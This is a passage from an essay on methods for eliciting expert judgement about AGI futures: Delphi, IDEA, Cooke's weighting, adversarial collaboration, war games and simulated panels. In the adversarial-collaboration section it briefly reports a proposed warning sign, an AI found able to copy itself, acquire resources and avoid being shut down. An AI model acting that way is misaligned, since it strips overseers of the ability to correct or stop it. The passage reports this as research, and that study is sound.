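This circularity can also extend across studies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a 2021 story about AI's near future that helped the Centre for Future Generations choose its factors. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, which the same team used for its estimates of computing power, and he was one of the experts who gave feedback on the drafts. Pavel and colleagues also cite *AI 2027*. Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom they thank for supporting their study's publication, was in the Centre for Future Generations' expert group. Such overlap is normal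 in a small field, and Kokotajlo is an obvious person to ask. But both studies organize their scenarios by centralization, and readers shouldn't count that as two independent findings.

A team can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand what would make it drop a scenario. For instance, it might drop one if most chip specialists say a necessary step is physically impossible. It can then show the final version to people who did not help write it, and ask them how likely it is and what objections they have. If the team also publishes the objections it rejected, readers can see whether experts could have changed anything important.

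### Why detailed stories seem likely

A detailed story often seems more probable than a vague one, although adding details can't make it more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The typical estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

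AI scenarios give many reasons for their outcomes. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' endings, a huge training run succeeds, rivals learn how it worked, a company releases the weights of a similar model, hackers remove its guardrails without damaging the model, and officials ignore the warnings. A wave of cyberattacks follows. If each of these five steps had a 60 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be 0.6^5, or about 8 percent. A reader who has just followed the story month by month may feel that it is far more likely.

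In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock tested how scenario exercises affect political forecasts. He asked specialists and well-informed outsiders to estimate the probabilities of different futures for Canada over five and ten years, including Quebec's secession. In the exercises, they considered more detailed versions of each broad outcome and imagined how it could happen. He ran similar exercises about Japan.

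People who had done the exercises gave higher probabilities to many of the futures they had imagined. They didn't lower their other probabilities enough to compensate, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100 percent. Tetlock's foxes were more affected than his hedgehogs, although they were generally the better forecasters. Foxes could see how each story might come true, while hedgehogs more easily dismissed stories that didn't fit their one theory.

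Quebec stayed in Canada, so the exercise worsened the forecasts of anyone it persuaded to expect secession. But the outcome was partly luck, because the side that wanted to stay won the 1995 referendum with only 50.6 percent of the vote. Vivid stories about change can also push people in the right direction if they expect too little of it. Most experts have underestimated AI progress, so a story about rapid progress might have improved many of their forecasts, even if it only made that future easier to imagine and gave them no better evidence.

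Making the probabilities add up to 100 percent corrects part of the problem. Suppose an expert separately gives four mutually exclusive futures 50, 40, 35 and 25 percent, for a total of 150. Dividing each by 1.5 reduces the highest to about 33 percent. But the ranking stays the same, so the top future may still be there because its story was the most vivid. It is better to ask experts for probabilities both before and after they read the stories, and to report both sets.

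### Does scenario work improve judgement?

Some experimental evidence suggests that scenario thinking can improve forecasts. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to a short training in scenario thinking, which taught them to consider more possible futures, but also to avoid predicting too much change and to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100 percent. These forecasters did somewhat better than those without training. Another group received training in probability, which helped at least as much. The results support scenario thinking combined with rules against its usual mistakes, but the questions mostly concerned events within about a year.

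Scenarios can also change decisions. In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that management students who used scenario planning were less influenced by how a decision was framed. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found that specialists judging long-term investments in freight transport rated an investment higher after a scenario in which it did well and lower after one in which it did badly. After working with several scenarios, the specialists tended to prefer more flexible investments. Flexibility is often sensible when the future is uncertain, but it costs money. The researchers couldn't wait decades to see which investments paid off.

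Tetlock also found a benefit. Imagining how events could have turned out differently reduced hindsight bias, the tendency of people to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. A government that remembers how surprised it was by one AI breakthrough may prepare better for the next.

None of these studies tested scenarios about AGI. GO-Science reports that departments have widely used its 2023 set and regularly ask for it, which shows that officials find the scenarios helpful, but not that their plans improved. GO-Science could test for improvement directly, and fairly cheaply, by giving the scenarios to half of a group of policy teams and an ordinary briefing of the same length to the other half. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had received the scenarios could then check whose plans coped better with surprises that neither document had mentioned.

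## Methods used beside or instead of interviews

Interviewees don't hear what the other experts said, seldom give numbers that researchers can compare, and never have to act on their predictions. Other ways of consulting experts change at least one of these conditions, but they usually have drawbacks of their own.

### Delphi

GO-Science recommends allowing three to six months for a Delphi. Suppose the panel has 14 experts on AI and world politics. In the first round, each expert names about ten issues in answer to an open question. The organizers pool the 140 or so answers and group similar ones, which might leave 60 issues. In the second round, each expert picks the ten most important issues without ranking them, and the organizers count the votes. In the third round, the organizers send back roughly the top 40 percent, here 24 issues. Each expert scores these out of ten for importance,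 and perhaps also for how urgently governments should respond. The organizers then rank the issues by average score.

Because the answers are anonymous, a young engineer can contradict a former minister without either losing face. Experts also see ideas they hadn't thought of, which they can't do in separate interviews. But the panel can't tell which answers come from people with relevant expertise. If an export-control lawyer names smuggling as the main weakness of chip controls, the others don't learn that the answer comes from someone who has seen smuggling cases.

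Opinions tend to converge over the rounds of a Delphi, which can be mistaken for progress. If every expert sees the group's median forecast and moves halfway towards it, the spread of opinion halves, even though nobody has learned anything about AI. The final averages can also hide an evenly split panel, so a Delphi should report the spread of scores as well.

GO-Science recommends Delphi for measuring how much experts' views differ, among other uses. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* is therefore too harsh in describing the method as a way of eliminating uncertainty by forcing experts to agree. GO-Science suggests holding a workshop on the largest differences if the panel agrees to give up its anonymity. It also warns organizers not to look only at the highest-scoring issues, because the others may need more research or become controversial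 later.

The second round of a Delphi study is the riskiest for scenario writers, because an issue that only one panelist knows about will probably get one vote and drop out before anyone scores it. A team that uses Delphi to collect factors should therefore keep the full list from the first round.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi method for obtaining numerical estimates. Experts first study the questions and answer them privately. They then see everyone's answers, discuss the reasons and settle what the questions mean. Finally, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and an analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

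Each question has four steps, which Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, word roughly as follows:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

An expert asked how many companies or governments will be able to build AGI in 2035 might give a low estimate of 2, a high estimate of 12, a best estimate of 5, and 60 percent confidence that the true number falls within that range. To compare this with other experts' answers, the analyst can adjust every range to the same confidence level, such as 80 percent. The simplest way is to multiply the distances from the best estimate by 80/60, which gives a range from 1 to about 14. An interviewer who asked the same person whether AGI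 would be "centralized" might have recorded only "yes, fairly", which can't be adjusted and compared in this way.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would become stranded. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored the answers once the true values were known. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals. Discussion improved the estimates further, partly because it revealed that people had read some questions differently. But the questions were about the near future of a closely monitored reef, so the test is weak evidence about forecasts of world politics in 2045.

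IDEA can also reduce the bias towards famous experts. Hemming and colleagues asked each participant to nominate three experts and three people who wouldn't usually count as experts but might have insight. IDEA can do little about who agrees to take part. Jiang and colleagues warn that eager volunteers may hold stronger opinions than other specialists, and recommend recording why people decline.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies IDEA to AI. Experts receive a complete model of how a particular harm could occur, then estimate each number in the model for AI systems of different capability and give their reasons in writing. The answers are easy to compare, but someone has to build the model first, and the experts don't estimate any factor it omits.

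IDEA can also collect factors if the team changes the first step. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants submitted issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. The organizers deliberately didn't seek consensus. This probably suits a scenario team better than the standard Delphi, because participants can defend an unpopular issue before the final scoring.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

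Roger Cooke's *Classical Model* weights each expert's forecasts by how well that expert answers test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. A simple average would give careless and careful experts equal influence. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the usual version, in which the expert gives three values for each question. By the expert's estimate, the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below the low value, an equal chance of falling above or below the middle value, and a 5 percent chance of exceeding the high value.

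These three values create four bands. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about 1 true answer should fall below the low value, 9 between low and middle, 9 between middle and high, and 1 above the high value. To measure how far an expert's results depart from this, the analyst takes the actual count *n* and the expected count *e* for each band and adds up the four results:

*T* = 2 × Σ *n* ln(*n*/*e*)

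The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large. Analysts calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *information score* is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

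Here are three invented experts, with a cut-off of 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious economist | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 44 percent |
| China scholar | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 56 percent |
| Confident engineer | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The engineer gave the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 true answers fell outside them. If the three experts put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20, 40 and 95 percent, a simple average would be 52 percent, while Cooke's weights would give 31 percent.

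The evidence for checking experts in this way is fairly good. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) looked at 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. However, a single expert often ends up with all the weight (*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, 2023), so a team could interview 26 people and publish one person's forecast.

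The method also takes a lot of experts' time. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), a study for a medical trial, three specialists answered ten test questions so that the team could weight their answers to five real ones.

### Why AGI makes test questions hard to write

A good question for testing experts resembles the one they are asked to forecast. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, experts forecast future changes in food prices, and the facilitator tested them on past changes. Experts who forecast the arrival of AGI can't be tested this way, because there are no past arrivals to ask about.

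The team could ask experts to forecast next quarter's scores on AI benchmarks, or how many advanced chips China will import this year, and soon check their answers. But these questions test short-term knowledge of technology and trade, and an expert who has that knowledge may still be poor at judging what a cabinet would do with AGI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-term questions but disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction, so their short-term scores couldn't be used to tell who was right about the long term.

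The answers to questions about AI progress also tend to share a cause. If a new training method improves every model, a well-calibrated expert who didn't foresee it may miss a dozen benchmark questions at once. Cooke's score counts these as a dozen separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations with related questions, the usual score rejected up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5 percent. Adding questions helps only up to a point. In this model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions are worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

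This could change the result in the example above. If the 20 questions provided only as much information as ten independent ones, the simplest correction would be to halve each *T*. The engineer's calibration score would then rise from 0.006 to 0.10, which is above the cut-off. The engineer would get 13 percent of the weight, and the combined forecast would rise from 31 to 41 percent. A scenario team can still use test questions to find badly overconfident experts, but it shouldn't base precise weights on them.

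### Structured disagreement

Experts interviewed separately can disagree about a danger without having to answer each other's arguments. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one about AI in April and May 2023 and published it as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried participants were specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

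At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved far towards the other, so ignorance of the other side's arguments can't explain much of the gap.

The two groups started from different assumptions about what usually happens. Sceptics thought that the world tends to change slowly, so any claim that humanity would suddenly end needed very strong evidence. The worried participants compared advanced AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, and noted that humans had wiped out many large animals. Each assumption makes the other side's view look extreme before anyone has discussed a particular AI system.

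The sceptics and the worried disagreed less about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. For a wider range of terrible outcomes over that period, the median estimates were 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent among the worried. Much of the dispute is therefore about the speed of AI progress, which scenario writers can use as an axis, unlike "optimists against pessimists".

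The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an independent evaluator finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. A commenter on the institute's summary of the study was unsure whether the self-copying test required AI to restart copies that someone had switched off or to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

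Rosenberg (2025) later published the work in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". But changing minds may be the wrong test of such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some of them had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

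The method shows why two camps disagree, but not how many people are in each. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between its groups is larger than it would be in a random sample of specialists. Few officials could spare the many hours such a project takes. A quicker version is to show each interviewee the best objection to their view, without saying who made it, and record the reply.

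### Intelligence Rising

In a game, participants have to decide what to do while someone else is trying to get ahead of them, whereas interviewees can say that Washington and Beijing would cooperate without having to give anything up themselves. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies competing to build very advanced AI.

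Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An independent specialist in elicitation questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen. Several patterns recurred:

- Teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, so there was seldom a single winner.
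- Companies emphasized safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally.
- American companies sided with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
- Players commonly stole model weights or algorithmic secrets.
- Conflict over Taiwan often came up and disrupted the supply of chips, but this slowed AI without stopping it.

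The facilitators' views changed too. They became more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Scenario writers could build a future around this last idea, which is much less familiar than "cooperate" or "win the race".

The game is not evidence that a race is likely, because its rules begin with conditions resembling one. The 43 games also can't be treated as 43 independent experiments, since they shared a design and a small group of facilitators. The facilitators reported patterns from experience, so "often" is as vague here as in RAND's interviews. The outside elicitor could question the facilitators' memories but had not watched the games. The players were also not the leaders they portrayed, and even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

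### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In RAND's exercises, participants meet with a simulated National Security Advisor and must recommend what the president should do. Predd and colleagues report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. First, participants learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support, saying it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI.

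An official in this position has to do more than say that AGI would be important, so participants had to ask whether the company's claim was true, what China would gain by reaching AGI first, and whether helping American companies might make a conflict more likely. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI recommended speeding up American work or slowing China's. Participants more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

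Participants' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought was left, and therefore how drastic their advice was. Someone who thinks AGI gives its first owner a lasting advantage may believe there are a few weeks to act and want to bypass the government's normal procedures, while someone who thinks of AGI as a very good office assistant has no reason to bypass them. An interviewer who asked only for recommendations could mistake this difference in definitions for a disagreement about China.

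RAND could test how much of the disagreement comes from the definition of AGI by giving three of six groups one definition and the other three another. It is harder to correct for the scenario itself, which presents as fact that Beijing is racing to AGI, a claim many China specialists doubt. The exercise can show how Americans might respond to such a report, but not whether they will receive one.

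### The Canadian workshop

CIGI based its scenarios on a workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025, attended by about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

In a workshop, specialists can correct one another on the spot, which they can't do in separate interviews. In Ottawa, the organizers built their scenarios on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In one scenario, a single country or company has a superintelligence that can be controlled, and in another there is a superintelligence that nobody controls.

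The participants received a background paper before the meeting, and CIGI adapted the published scenarios from it. So the organizers chose the futures before the experts discussed them, as in RAND's interviews. CIGI's report is better in one respect, because it summarizes the discussion in a separate appendix. But it draws its main messages from both the workshop and the literature, so readers can't always tell whether a recommendation came from the 30 participants. Participants could comment on a draft, and CIGI notes that the final version doesn't necessarily reflect all their views.

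### A panel played by one language model

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, propose replacing the experts with a language model. They tried this on Germany's energy transition, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They had the model play five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context, and instructed it to argue, avoid agreeing too quickly, and then reach one consensus on each item.

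The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three possible states each, such as low, medium and high public acceptance. It then judged how strongly each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of every other factor. That takes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, and a human panel that spent one minute on each would need more than 31 hours. A computer used the scores to simulate 10,000 paths to 2050, and ten more simulated people, representing groups such as industry, unions and consumers, picked one of these paths.

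Ross and Ross argue that this method makes scenarios cheap enough for poorer countries and fast enough to update within days. They also kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so critics can check every step, which nobody can do with RAND's interviews. However, they report no comparison with a human panel. The chosen path reaches net-zero emissions, but the panel had instructions to prefer such paths, so the result is weak evidence of what real stakeholders would choose.

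The five simulated experts all come from one model and probably share its errors, so they are not five independent sources. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size would be 5/(1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.1. Their arguments with each other are not evidence of real disagreement, because they were instructed to argue. Using several different models would help somewhat, though they are trained on much of the same text.

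A simulated panel can do more than repeat what people have published. Models can reason their way to new results, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows, and a model might find that two published claims about chips are incompatible. But a simulated panel can't replace interviews as a source of private knowledge, which is the best reason to interview experts. It has no information about an unpublished quarrel in a ministry or an AI system that a company hasn't announced. When a model plays a Chinese official, it has to rely on what such officials say in public and what others write about them.

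Language models now also draft some of the literature they imitate when they play experts. Sarma and colleagues state that language models did most of the drafting of their 2026 review, under the direction of human researchers who checked the facts. If future models learn from such reports and then play the experts, an idea that began as one model's summary could seem to have many supporters.

It helps to run a simulated panel before the interviews. The team gives it the same questions and lists the factors in its answers. If human experts later raise a factor that isn't on the list, the interviews probably added it. The team can also use the panel to find confusing questions before interviewing a minister.

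### AI interviewers and forecasters

Language models can also conduct interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic published a study in which its model Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they use AI in their work. An AI interviewer can work in many languages, keep full transcripts and follow up on answers.

A survey could also measure framing effects by showing draft scenarios to half the participants before questioning them, then comparing how many in each group mention centralization. With 13 people per group, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 38 percentage points, compared with about 7 points with 400 per group. There are certainly 800 AI researchers, though there may not be 800 specialists in both AGI and world politics.

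However, the people scenario writers most need may refuse to be interviewed by an AI model. A former intelligence official has good reason not to tell secrets to a commercial company's model, and a Chinese engineer has even more. Interviewees may also wonder who will read their answers if researchers use Anthropic's model to interview them about regulating Anthropic. Human interviewers will probably remain better at earning this trust.

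AI forecasters have a stronger record. In Metaculus's comparison for summer 2026, they tied with professional forecasters.

A scenario team could therefore have AI estimate the chance of each milestone in a scenario every week, which no panel of experts would tolerate. The team would learn quickly if a scenario written in March had become much less plausible by June. But a tie between people and AI on one summer's questions doesn't show that either can forecast the balance of power in 2045. An AI forecaster can also only estimate the chance of an event that someone has thought to ask about.

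### Matching methods to distortions

| Distortion in interviews | Method that best addresses it | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Experts never consider one another's ideas | Delphi | Voting removes factors that few people know about |
| People read a question differently or answer vaguely | IDEA | Someone has to choose the right questions |
| Overconfident experts count as much as careful ones | Cooke's weighting | Good test questions about AGI are scarce |
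| Opposing views go unanswered | Structured disagreement | It doesn't show how common each view is |
| Experts ignore how rivals would react | Games | The rules may assume a race |
| Advice hides different ideas of AGI | Crisis exercises that vary the definition | The crisis itself may be unrealistic |
| Specialists misunderstand other fields | Workshops | Organizers usually choose the scenarios beforehand |
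| Wording or drafts influence the answers | AI interviews with randomly assigned versions | Officials may refuse to take part |
| Probabilities go out of date | AI forecasters | Their long-range accuracy is unknown |
| Whole groups of experts are missing | None of these; researchers have to recruit them | Some people can't speak safely |
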